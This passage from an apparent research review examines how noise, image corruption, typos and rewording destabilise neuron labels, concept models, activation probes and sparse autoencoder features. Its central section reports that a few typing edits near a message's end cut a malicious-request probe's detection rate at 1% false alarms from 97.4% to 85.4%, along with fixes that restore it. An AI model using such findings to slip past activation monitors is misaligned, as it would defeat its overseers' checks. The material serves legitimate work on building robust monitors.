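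Network Dissection's labels don't change in the first two blocks, but MILAN's descriptions do. If noise barely changes where the early neurons respond, some of the changes in MILAN's descriptions may come from the captioning network misdescribing noisy images. A simple test would use the images and regions selected in the noisy run but show the captioning network the clean versions. Without this test, MILAN's 42% can't be interpreted as the share of neurons that noise affects.

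Labels for neurons in deeper layers may be less stable because the noise has passed through more layers. These labels also tend to name objects and scenes instead of colours and textures, and an object label may have more close alternatives. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The type of noise makes a large difference to Network Dissection. At a nominal level of 0.02, Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, changed 12.5% of the labels in block 5, compared with 5.9% for Gaussian noise and 1.2% for uniform noise. Bernoulli and Gaussian noise affected MILAN about equally, with average similarities of 0.730 and 0.742 in block 5 at 0.05. We therefore can't predict how much a given kind of noise will disturb the labels from its standard deviation alone.

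Deliberately designed perturbations are far more effective than random noise at changing neuron labels. They changed over 80% of Network Dissection's labels in the higher layers while altering fewer than 10% of the images.

### When has a description changed?

A Network Dissection label has changed if the word is different. MILAN's descriptions are free text, so Srivastava and colleagues compared them using the F1-BERT score, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. They counted a description as changed if the score was 0.642 or lower.

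To choose this cutoff, they judged by hand whether the two descriptions in each of 500 random pairs meant the same thing. They then picked the score that gave as many false alarms as misses. These errors cancel in the total, so the cutoff gives the right number of changes for those 500 pairs, but it may misclassify individual pairs.

The cutoff's errors may not cancel out when a different share of descriptions has changed. Suppose it flags 10% of the unchanged descriptions and misses 10% of the changed ones. If half of the 500 pairs had really changed, it would flag 225 of those and 25 others, which gives the correct total of 250. But if only 5% of descriptions had really changed, it would flag 4.5% correctly and 9.5% wrongly, for a total of 14%. MILAN's figures for weak noise could be too high for this reason. At a standard deviation of 0.01, 18.4% of its descriptions were counted as changed,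 compared with 0.8% of Network Dissection's labels.

The published examples show how rough the score can be. "Doors" and "wall" score 0.858, so a switch between them counts as no change. "Blue areas in pictures" and "blue skies" score 0.552, and "vertical lines" and "fencing" score 0.327, so a switch within either pair counts as a change, even though both descriptions could fit the same neuron.

However, the trend doesn't depend on the cutoff. MILAN's average similarity in block 5 falls from 0.886 at a noise standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.832 at 0.02 and 0.742 at 0.05. Noise clearly alters the descriptions, but the percentage of neurons whose description changes in meaning is much less certain.

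### Near-ties between concepts

Network Dissection has no text-similarity cutoff, but a tiny change in a unit's responses can still change its label if two concepts are nearly tied. The method keeps only the top-ranked concept for each unit, although Bau and colleagues note that one unit might detect several.

The neuron whose maps cover 1,000 pixels has 390 of them on buses. Suppose vans also cover 2,000 pixels, and the neuron has 385 of its active pixels on them. A second neuron has the same overlap with buses, but its second-best match is "bed", with 130 of the 2,000 bed pixels active.

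| | Overlap with "bus" | Overlap with runner-up | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1, clean | 0.149 | 0.147 (van) | bus |
| Neuron 1, 10 active pixels move from buses to vans | 0.145 | 0.152 (van) | van |
| Neuron 2, clean | 0.149 | 0.045 (bed) | bus |
| Neuron 2, 200 active pixels move from buses to background | 0.068 | 0.045 (bed) | bus |

Neuron 1's label changes although 99% of its active pixels stay the same, while neuron 2 keeps its label after losing half of its response to buses. Counting changed labels would therefore make neuron 2 seem more robust to the noise than neuron 1, even though neuron 2's behaviour changed far more.

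Srivastava and colleagues report how many labels changed, but not how far each winning concept was ahead of the runner-up, so we can't tell how many of the 18% were near-ties. They also count a switch from "bus" to "van" the same as a switch from "bus" to "bed".

When a neuron's highest overlap with any concept is low, that concept can't lead the next-best one by much. One example neuron overlaps with "bus" by 0.15 and another with "pot" by 0.07, so "pot" can lead the second neuron's next-best label by at most 0.07. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises Network Dissection for accepting any overlap above 0.04 as a match, and adds that few units pass this threshold and that the best published examples reach only about 0.30. Many labels may therefore have been weak before any noise was added.

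### How large a lead does a label need?

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) study a related question, whether a different sample of clean images would give a neuron the same label. Their theory assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true similarity to the neuron exceeds every other candidate's by at least Δ.

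The simplest case measures similarity by accuracy, which is the share of images on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. Their bound then implies that the chance of choosing a wrong concept is at most p if the number of images is at least

2 · ln(2C / p) / Δ²,

where C is the number of candidate concepts. With 1,000 candidates and p = 5%, a lead of 0.1 requires about 2,100 images, and a lead of 0.01 about 212,000. Halving the lead quadruples the requirement. These are worst-case figures, so a label may be stable with far fewer images.

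Network Dissection's overlap score includes only images in which the neuron is active or the concept is present, which makes labels for rare concepts less certain. Srivastava and colleagues found that most concepts appear in fewer than 5% of Broden's images.

Yan and colleagues also propose a check. They draw 100 new datasets from the original images, with replacement, and label the neuron on each one. They then report the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If a neuron is labeled "bus" in 60 runs and "van" in 36, they report both labels. This makes a near-tie visible, so a change from "bus" to "van" under noise no longer looks like a failure.

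On ResNet-50, another image classifier, this procedure gave more stable results for Network Dissection than for CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to text concepts with a vision-language model. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection benefits from information about where a concept is in the image. This may also contribute to its lead over MILAN under noise.

Resampling would also be a useful baseline for the noise experiment. If noise changes 18% of labels but a new sample of clean images changes 15%, most of the instability is not specific to noise. But resampling can't replace a noise test, because all 100 datasets come from the same images. If every image has the same flaw, the labels may all agree and still be wrong.

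### How the similarity score creates ties

Some ties come from the score that compares neurons with concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues put the evaluation methods of 19 studies into a common form, where each score compares a list of the neuron's activations with a list of the inputs that show the concept. They then ran two tests on 18 scores. The missing labels test deletes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until the concept is twice as common, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

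| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 98.7% of neurons | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Overlap, as in Network Dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Recall here is the share of the neuron's activating images that show the concept. Researchers measure it when they look only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and check whether a label fits them. In the earlier example, the neuron responds to two dogs and a cat but not to the bear, monkey or flamingo, so "pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 1.

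Noise can break that tie in favour of the wrong label, "animal". If it makes the neuron respond to the bear as well, the recall of "pet" falls to 0.75 while that of "animal" stays at 1. The overlap score is still higher for "pet" (0.75) than for "animal" (0.67). A better score can therefore prevent some label changes without making the neuron more robust.

Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. To pass, a score only has to fall by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so competing concepts can still have nearly equal scores. Neither test adds noise to the inputs. Network Dissection's overlap score passes both tests, yet noise changed 18% of its labels.

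Correlation did best in a further test on neurons whose correct labels were known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 means every correct label scores higher than every incorrect one, correlation averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for overlap and 0.67 for recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think overlap loses information by reducing activations to on or off. This may matter under noise too, because a very small change can switch off an activation that was just above the threshold.

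*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) addresses ties between candidate labels by also using similar images that barely activate the neuron. If cats often sit in cartons, a neuron that responds to cartons may get the label "cat" from the images that activate it most strongly. Similar images that show cats without cartons and barely activate the neuron can rule out that label.

Other recent methods may create more near-ties. *LINE* (2026) uses a large language model to write unrestricted descriptions of neurons, so several phrases can fit a neuron equally well. Testing such a method under noise would again require a rule for when two phrases mean the same thing.

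None of these later papers repeats the noise experiment. The percentages for random noise therefore come from a single network and a single team.

### Concept-based models under image corruption

Concept bottleneck models avoid the need to label neurons after training. The model first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "wing" or "striped", and then predicts the class from these scores alone. Because the names are fixed, corrupting an image can change the scores but not the names.

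*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) compares the concepts active on clean CIFAR-100 images with those active on corrupted versions of the same images. The 15 types of corruption include noise, blur and weather effects. Overlap is measured with the same ratio as in Network Dissection. A value of 0.3 means that if 20 concepts are active on each version, only about 9 are the same.

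The baseline scores a concept by the cosine between the image's embedding and the embedding of the concept's name. Its overlap fell to about 0.3 under noise, even at the mildest of five severities. The noise must therefore have changed the image embedding's direction, not just its norm.

The stability of their own method was about 0.3 higher on average and stayed above 0.7 at the highest severity. The method places images and concepts in hyperbolic space, a curved space suited to hierarchies, and gives each concept a cone, which is wider for more general concepts. A concept is active if the image falls inside its cone.

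The comparison may exaggerate the difference. The baseline gives every concept a continuous score, and Uyterlinde and colleagues applied a cutoff so that it had as many active concepts as their method. A small change can then switch off concepts just above the cutoff, much as it can change a neuron's label when two labels nearly tie. Very general concepts also make stability easy to achieve, since a model that activated the same concepts for every image would score a perfect 1. They removed the most general fifth of the concepts, and their method classified images more accurately under 13 of the 15 corruptions, so its concepts must still carry information. Comparing the active concepts of unrelated clean images would show how much of the overlap occurs regardless of the image.

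Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied errors in the concept annotations used for training, rather than noise in the images, and found that a small group of susceptible concepts caused most of the loss in performance. If image noise also affects some concepts much more than others, an average over all concepts could hide this.

It is less clear whether a concept bottleneck makes the final prediction more robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a concept model with an ordinary classifier built on the same network in *Interpretable but Fragile?*. They used an image generator to alter images, either by adding noise to its internal code or by switching named concepts on or off. On bird images, the concept model changed its prediction more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength tested, but after correction for multiple comparisons,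 the difference was significant only when five of the 15 concepts were switched. On a simpler dataset of ten everyday classes, both models were almost perfectly stable.

Switching a concept changes what the image shows, so it isn't input corruption, and a changed prediction may be correct. More usefully for readouts, Zhang and colleagues found that the number of concepts the generator changed was a poor guide to whether the concept model's prediction would change. The distance the model's vector of concept scores moved was a better guide, because the model relies on some concepts much more than others.

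## How do typing errors affect probes on language models?

Typing errors corrupt text much as noise corrupts an image. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, cite an estimate that over 40% of the messages people send to language models contain typos or grammatical mistakes. They measured how far such errors move the activations of three language models, and how many malicious requests a probe misses with these errors present.

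A typo replaces a token with a different one and sometimes splits the word into several tokens. Attention can then carry the disturbance to later tokens. Many probes read only one position, often the marker that closes the user's message, so a typo affects them only if the disturbance reaches that position.

### How far do the activations rotate?

David and colleagues took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, using only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. At the misspelt token, the average angle between the clean and misspelt activation vectors was between 43 and 56 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with no consistent trend across layers. The norm barely changed, so the typo mainly rotates the vector.

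A large rotation is expected at this position because the model is processing a different token there. The effect fades quickly on later tokens. In Llama, it fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens at all four layers tested, and the deepest layers of Qwen and Gemma showed the same decay. The effects of two well-separated typos roughly add up, since the disturbance after the second was 1.8 to 2 times as large as after one.

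In their discussion, David and colleagues write that ordinary typing variation rotates the activation at the end of the message by 43 to 56 degrees. But that is the rotation at the typo itself. Their measurements at the closing marker, where the probe reads, are mostly much smaller. These are for layer 31 of Llama:

| Change to the prompt | Distance to the closing marker | Rotation at the marker |
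| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
| Final question mark becomes a full stop | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Final question mark becomes a slash | 1 token | 26.4° |
| An unrelated prompt instead | – | 34.6° |

A single typo in the middle of a long message hardly moves the activation that the probe reads, but one wrong character at the end can move it three quarters as far as replacing the whole prompt. The angle between unrelated prompts is fairly small, at 34.6 degrees, because every message ends with the same marker. This makes it an unfair comparison for the rotation at a misspelt token, where the tokens themselves differ.

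In short prompts, every typo is close to the end. Misspelling "France" as "Crance" in a question about its capital rotated the activation at the marker by 44.2 degrees, although Llama still answered "Paris".

### What can a rotation do to a probe's score?

If an activation vector of norm R rotates by an angle θ, its tip moves a distance of

2R · sin(θ/2),

which is the length of the chord between two points on a circle of radius R. For a probe whose weight vector has length 1, the score can't change by more than this distance. The toy vector A = (3, 4) has norm 5, so a rotation of 4.7 degrees changes its score by at most 0.41, and one of 26.4 degrees by at most 2.28.

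A's score is 1.8, so the smaller rotation can't flip its verdict. The bound allows a flip at 26.4 degrees, but the score changes by the full distance the vector moves only if the vector moves parallel to the probe's weights. A starts about 16 degrees from the "malicious" direction u. Rotating it another 26.4 degrees away lowers its projection from 4.8 to 3.68 and its score to 0.68, which still counts as malicious. A rotation of 43 degrees in the same direction would flip the verdict.

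B = (3.5, 0) is much easier to misclassify because its score of −0.2 is close to the threshold. Rotating it 7.9 degrees towards u raises the score to 0.06, so replacing a question mark with a full stop could be enough to make the probe classify a harmless prompt as malicious.

The angle limits how much a typing error can affect a probe but doesn't predict the actual effect, so we have to test the probe. Activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, and a displacement in a random direction typically changes the projection onto any given direction by only about 1/64 of the displacement's length. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) similarly argues that when the model changes instead of the text, a measured change in the representation doesn't by itself mean that a probe has stopped working.

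### Why a small fall in AUC can hide many missed requests

David and colleagues trained a linear probe on clean prompts from 29 public datasets, with 168,440 prompts in total, about a third of them malicious. The probe reads layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B at the closing marker. For the test, they made up to five edits to each held-out prompt:

- a typo in the last word
- a typo in an earlier word
- a capital letter just before a punctuation mark
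- a full stop in place of a final question mark
- a final full stop added or removed

On average, this changed 3.3 characters per prompt.

| | Clean | Misspelt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% |

Typing errors lower AUC by about half a percentage point, but they lower the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate by 12 points. AUC falls less because it counts every pair of a malicious and a harmless prompt, and most pairs are easy to rank correctly. The share caught at a 1% false positive rate depends only on how malicious prompts compare with the highest-scoring harmless ones.

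Suppose that 97 of 100 malicious prompts score above every harmless prompt, and the other three score above all but the top 5% of harmless prompts. The AUC is 1 − 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.9985, and a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 97 malicious prompts. If typos lower the scores of another 12 malicious prompts to the same level as those three, the AUC falls only to 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925, but the detector catches 85 malicious prompts instead of 97.

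Moving the threshold doesn't restore the lost performance without causing more false alarms, because the 85.4% TPR was already measured with a new threshold, chosen so that 1% of the misspelt harmless prompts raise an alarm. A new threshold can correct a uniform shift in scores, but the typos changed the ranking of the prompts. Lowering the threshold until 5% of harmless prompts raise an alarm brings the TPR back to 96.7%, but 10,000 harmless messages then cause 500 false alarms instead of 100.

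Typos damaged the ranking by greatly changing the scores of a few prompts, while leaving most nearly unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score of malicious prompts stayed the same, but 5% of these prompts lost 0.49 or more. Harmless prompts scored higher on average, and 5% of them gained at least 0.185.

A more complex classifier at the same position doesn't help. A small neural network that read only the closing marker lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe.

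The edits rarely changed how the models understood a request. David and colleagues had another language model compare 594 pairs of responses to clean and misspelt prompts, some with far more typos than the five edits produce. It judged the intent to be preserved in 94.6% of pairs. After the five edits, 82% to 96% of the responses were also equivalent in substance, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

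### Reading one position or many

A probe can also combine information from many tokens, which is called pooling. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) gives formulas for several pooling methods. A mean probe averages the scores of all tokens, a max probe takes the highest score, and a softmax probe takes an average weighted towards high scores.

Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a malicious prompt has a score of 1, and a typo lowers the last one to −3. A last-token probe gives −3, while the mean is 0.8 and the maximum is still 1. If typos lower half of the scores to −3, the mean falls to −1, but the maximum stays at 1. However, taking the maximum can cause a false alarm if a typo raises the score of a single token in a harmless prompt.

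David and colleagues compared five probes, based on designs from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), under two kinds of typing error. The first was the same five edits, mostly near the end of the prompt. The second was much harsher, with a typo in every second word. The table gives the change in TPR at 1% FPR in percentage points.

| Probe | Tokens it reads | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
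| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Closing marker | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, on averaged activations | Last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, averaged | All | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, with learned weights | All | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, with maximum scores | All | −0.5 | −3.9 |

All the pooled probes withstand errors near the end. The linear probe at the closing marker loses less performance when half of the words contain typos than when the errors are near the end, probably because the typo test doesn't change the final punctuation. For a probe that reads one position, the location of an error can matter more than the number of errors.

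When typos are spread throughout the text, the averaged neural network goes from the best probe to the worst. David and colleagues attribute this to its uniform average, which can't give corrupted tokens less weight, whereas attention and maximum scores can. This fits the toy example but can't be the full explanation, because the linear probe on the last 16 tokens also uses a uniform average and loses only 4.5 points. The neural network transforms each token's activation before averaging, and this transformation may work poorly on misspelt tokens.

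The harsher test also affects the language models. With a typo in every second word, only 50% to 76% of the responses were equivalent to those for clean text. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), which simulates typos using the keyboard layouts of different languages, also found that typos noticeably reduced the performance of both small and large models. Some of the probes' losses under heavy misspelling may therefore reflect changes in how the model interpreted the text.

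### Training on misspelt text

Training the probe on prompts with typing errors recovered about 70% of the loss. David and colleagues gave each training prompt a random combination of one to four edits, then tested the new probe on the fixed set of five. At 1% FPR, it caught 93.8% of the misspelt malicious prompts, up from 85.4%, which left a gap of 3.7 points. It also performed slightly better on clean text.

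Unfamiliar combinations of errors don't fully explain the gap. Replacing a final full stop with a slash, a single edit that the probe had seen in training, also reduced its TPR to 93.8%. Replacing a question mark with a full stop left it at 98.0%.

### Reading after a fixed suffix

Another fix is to apply the probe away from the typing errors. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. David and colleagues continue from this cache with a fixed text of about 30 tokens, read the activation at the end of that text, and then discard the added text so it doesn't affect the model's answer to the user.

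They retrained the linear probe at this new position, still on clean prompts. It caught 99.3% of malicious prompts without typos and 98.7% with them. Unlike training on misspelt text, the method doesn't require predicting which errors users will make.

Distance from the typo is only part of the explanation. In a separate test on 100 prompts, placing the suffix in a system message instead of the user's message roughly halved the rotation at the end of the suffix. For a single typo, the reduction was about 9 degrees at layer 31, which implies that about 9 degrees remained. That is more than the 4.7 degrees measured ten tokens after a typo with no suffix, although the typos may have been in different places. The retrained probe seems to work despite the remaining rotation, perhaps because little of it is along the probe's weights.

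The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds to single requests. For 32 short messages processed together, it added 71 milliseconds to a base time of 201 milliseconds, or about 35%. For the longest messages, the increase was about 3%.

### Larger losses on unseen datasets

All the results so far come from test prompts drawn from the same 29 datasets as the training prompts. To test the probes on unfamiliar text, David and colleagues repeatedly trained them on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. They could compute the TPR at 1% FPR only for the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. The linear probe's average TPR on clean text was 38.9%, compared with 97.4% on familiar datasets, so changing the dataset lowered it far more than the typos did.

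At a fixed threshold, the same probe classified almost every prompt in one set of harmless tool-use conversations as malicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also describes long texts and multi-turn conversations as difficult for probes.

On unseen datasets, the five edits lowered the linear probe's TPR by only 3.5 points on average. This doesn't mean the probe had become more robust, because on two of the datasets it caught less than 3% of malicious prompts even without typos, so its TPR could barely fall. On the two where it worked best, its TPR fell from 93.5% to 85.4% and from 82.4% to 71.2%, similar to the original loss.

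The suffix didn't reduce the effect of typos here. It raised the TPR on clean text to 47.2%, but typos then lowered it by 4.5 points, slightly more than without the suffix. The probe with the suffix still caught more misspelt malicious prompts, about 43% compared with 35%, but this is because it performs better on unfamiliar text in general. The loss may be as small as 0.6 points only for text that resembles the training data.

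Even the improvement on clean text depends on the suffix's wording. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) compared several suffixes on Llama-3.1-8B and newer Qwen and Gemma models, again testing on datasets the probe had not seen. The table gives the change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points, relative to no suffix.

| Instruction in the suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
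| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the message carefully | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

A neutral suffix had helped Llama in the earlier paper, but here, with different wording and a different selection of datasets, it lowered the TPR by 9.1 points. AUC again barely reflected the drop, falling by only 0.4 points. Naming the two classes worked best on Llama and Gemma. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) had already found that describing the task to GPT-4o before reading its activations made probes generalise better.

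David and Fomin didn't repeat the tests with typing errors, so we don't know whether naming the classes also protects a probe against typos. The original typo results for probes come from one layer of one model. Only the findings about the rotation and its decay have support from three models.

### Does the information survive in misspelt text?

The partial success of retraining suggests that misspelt prompts still contain most of the information about malicious intent. Results are less encouraging for probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained such probes for ten language models. They altered the statements with up to five typos, stray punctuation or other changes, and trained and tested a new probe on each altered version. A drop in AUC therefore can't come from testing a probe on a kind of text it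 wasn't trained on.

AUC still fell in most models as the statements became more unusual, which Haller and colleagues measured by the probability each model assigned to the text. They conclude that the representation of truth depends on familiar wording. That may be too strong, because they chose the layer that worked best on the original statements, and the information might survive at another layer or in another form.

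The decline also differs greatly between models. On simple true-or-false statements, the slope relating AUC to improbability was −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B with a nonlinear probe, −1.53 for the 70B version and −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. A flat slope can mean either that a representation is robust or that the probe never worked well. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC started at only 0.59.

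Typos may affect probes for truth more than probes for malicious intent. A typo in a single name can remove the information that makes a statement true, while the intent of a request usually shows in several words.

### Rewording and rounding errors

Rewording can change every token in a prompt without introducing an error. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a direction for honesty in five kinds of language model. The direction's AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original form of the questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, where 0.5 is chance. Replacing individual words lowered the AUC about as much as changing the sentence structure or translating the question into another language and back. The drops should have differed more if the amount of rewording caused them, so the direction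 may have depended on something that all the paraphrases lacked.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) identified prompts for which paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. Every method of predicting that behaviour did worse on these prompts than on the rest, even when tested only on the original wording. An average over all prompts can therefore hide a group for which both the model and the probe are unreliable.

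For comparison, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much probe results change when the text stays the same. Changing the number of prompts processed at once (the batch size) changes how a computer rounds its calculations. At a common low precision, this moved activations by about 1% of their length, equivalent to a rotation of at most 0.6 degrees. Across 768 probes for sentiment and spam, changes in batch size and precision flipped only 0.076% of prompt classifications.

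For probes reading the model's own output, 12.9% of verdicts changed when rounding led the model to write different words, compared with at most 0.15% when it did not. Khatri also found that changes in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Typing errors could also cause flips in both directions, so the 12-point loss in TPR is a lower bound on the share of malicious prompts whose verdicts changed.

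## Do sparse autoencoder features survive rewording?

Rewording deactivates many latents that were only just active, while strongly active ones usually stay active. A small shift in the activation vector can replace one latent with another, because an SAE activates only a few of its thousands of latents and many of them have similar directions. By contrast, a probe's classification changes only if its score crosses a threshold.

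### How one latent replaces another

On A = (3, 4), the toy SAE's latents score 3, 4 and 4.8, so TopK with k = 1 keeps the third, whose direction is (0.8, 0.6). Rotating A by 11 degrees away from the third latent gives about (2.18, 4.50), with scores of 2.18, 4.50 and 4.44. TopK now keeps the second latent, although the third latent's score has fallen by only 7%. The malicious-request probe, which has the same direction as the third latent, would score 1.44, and its classification would not change.

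*Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (Luther and Seung, 2022) analysed a related problem in sparse coding, the older method from which SAEs descend. For each input, sparse coding uses an optimisation instead of an encoder to search for coefficients that reconstruct the input from a learned dictionary of directions. An L1 penalty keeps most coefficients at zero.

Suppose two dictionary elements d₁ and d₂, each of length 1, are active, and the input changes by ε(d₁ − d₂) for some small ε. The first coefficient rises by ε and the second falls by ε, so the code moves a distance of ε√2. The input moves only ε√(2 − 2d₁·d₂), because similar elements largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The code therefore changes more than the input by a factor, or gain, of

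1 / √(1 − d₁·d₂).

The gain is 1.58 when the cosine between the elements is 0.6, as it is for the toy SAE's second and third latents, and 10 when the cosine is 0.99.

Larger groups of elements can cancel more completely than any pair within them. Luther and Seung trained a dictionary of 784 elements on images of handwritten digits, and the code for one digit used 122 elements. No two of these had a cosine much above 0.6, but a combination of many of them gave a gain of 6.33. A single pair would need a cosine of 0.975 to reach that gain.

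How much the codes change depends on the direction in which the input changes. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, most of which have no effect on the active coefficients, so the codes were fairly robust to noise. Slightly warping a digit moved the image along high-gain directions. For the same amount of pixel change, the codes changed more under a warp than under a shift towards a different image. The hidden layer of a small network trained to classify digits changed less under a warp than under such a shift, as we would want.

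Rewording probably resembles warping more than random noise, because it changes a text in structured ways, but Luther and Seung tested only images. Also, unlike the toy example, the analysis assumes the same elements stay active and describes how much their coefficients change. An SAE computes its scores in one pass, without the optimisation. If a latent's encoder weights have length 1, its score can't change by more than the distance the activation vector moves, just like a probe's. SAEs may therefore avoid some of this amplification, but they still have to select which latents to keep.

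### When theory guarantees a stable code

Sparse codes can also be provably stable. *Working Locally Thinking Globally* (2017) proves this for convolutional sparse coding, which uses the same small dictionary elements at every position of an image. Let ε be the largest amount of noise in any small patch of the input. If the sparsity penalty is 4ε, the noisy input activates only elements that are also in the clean code. Every element whose clean coefficient exceeds 7.5ε stays active, though weaker ones may drop out.

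Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, describe this result as showing that the active set does not change, but the theorem guarantees something weaker.

The theorem assumes that the clean input is a combination of sufficiently few dictionary elements, and that the penalty grows in proportion to the noise. Learned dictionaries may not meet its conditions. Luther and Seung's dictionary was far from satisfying the restricted isometry property, a related condition that requires sparse codes and the signals they produce to have about the same length.

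Dai and colleagues used the idea to make an image classifier more robust. They replaced the first convolutional layer of ResNet-18 with a sparse coding layer, trained it on clean images with a penalty of 0.1, and raised the penalty at test time when the layer reconstructed its inputs poorly. With Gaussian noise on the CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy over five severities was 44.4% for the ordinary network, 50.6% with the penalty fixed at 0.1 and 64.9% with the adjusted penalty. The best penalty rose steadily with the severity of the noise, as expected from the theory. However, the adjustment requires knowing the type of noise, and Dai and colleagues did not measure whether the same elements stayed active.

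Raising the thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE would be a similar adjustment. TopK SAEs have no equivalent because they select k latents however much the input has changed. With either adjustment, a threshold high enough to suppress the effects of rewording would also remove weak latents that may carry real information.

### What one synonym changes

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested five pairs of language models and SAEs on short texts, mostly 5 to 30 tokens long. They asked GPT-4.1-mini for 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. They added the beginning of a sentence about the text's topic after every text and read the SAE at the last token. That token was the same in every version, so any change had to come through attention.

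The table gives the share of the most active latents that the original and the altered text had in common.

| Model | Latents in the SAE | Overlap after one synonym |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

Li and colleagues also followed individual latents, and none of those they selected switched on or off in any of the five pairs.

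The two results are compatible because they concern different latents. For each text, Li and colleagues tested whether the five latents with the highest activations would switch off and whether five with the lowest would switch on. The first group is far above the cutoff, while the second is far below it and probably includes dead latents, which never activate on any input. The overlap is measured across all active latents, including those near the cutoff. If an SAE has 100 active latents and swapping in a synonym replaces the 30 weakest with others, the overlap is 70% even though the top five haven't changed.

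Anyone who uses the full list of active latents to summarize a text should therefore expect about three in ten entries to change when one word is replaced with a synonym. Comparing two texts by the latents they share has the same problem. Relying on one strongly active latent is safer, at least under this mild change. The test does not cover monitors that have to detect a weakly active latent.

Some of the drop in overlap may also be correct behavior, because a latent that represents a particular word should switch off when a synonym replaces that word. Li and colleagues didn't separate these latents from ones that represent a text's topic or tone.

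Deliberately chosen changes to a single token disrupt latents much more than synonyms do, and can switch off even strongly active ones. Li and colleagues tested whether the language model had lost the information by running linear probes on its activations for the altered texts. The probes were for four broad concepts, such as harmful intent or positive sentiment. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the share of cases the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points.

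So the activations still contained the broad concept in nearly all cases, and much of the instability must come from the SAE. But the check counts only missed cases, so a probe that fired on everything would pass it. It also doesn't cover the narrower features that most latents represent, and the new token may actually have changed some of those.

### Do latents fire on new text of the same kind?

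Rewording one text tests only latents that are already active on it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) instead measures how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that usually activate it.

For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote about ten new passages with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the latent, because an inaccurate description could produce the wrong kind of text and make a reliable latent look unreliable.

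The new passages were good imitations. Human judges, who did not know where the passages came from, rated 62 that had not activated their latent. They called 79% of these indistinguishable from the latent's usual examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that were easy to interpret according to an automated test, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Such a latent might look like a harmful-request detector because it fires only on harmful requests, yet miss most of them.

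The 82 latents are about 6% of those that were easy to interpret, and some of them may have scored low by chance. With ten independent passages, a latent that fires on 80% of such text has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or lower. Chance does not plausibly explain the 23 lowest scores. Three of the eight latents that never fired may have failed because their new passages began with the words that should have activated them, so the model had no preceding context.

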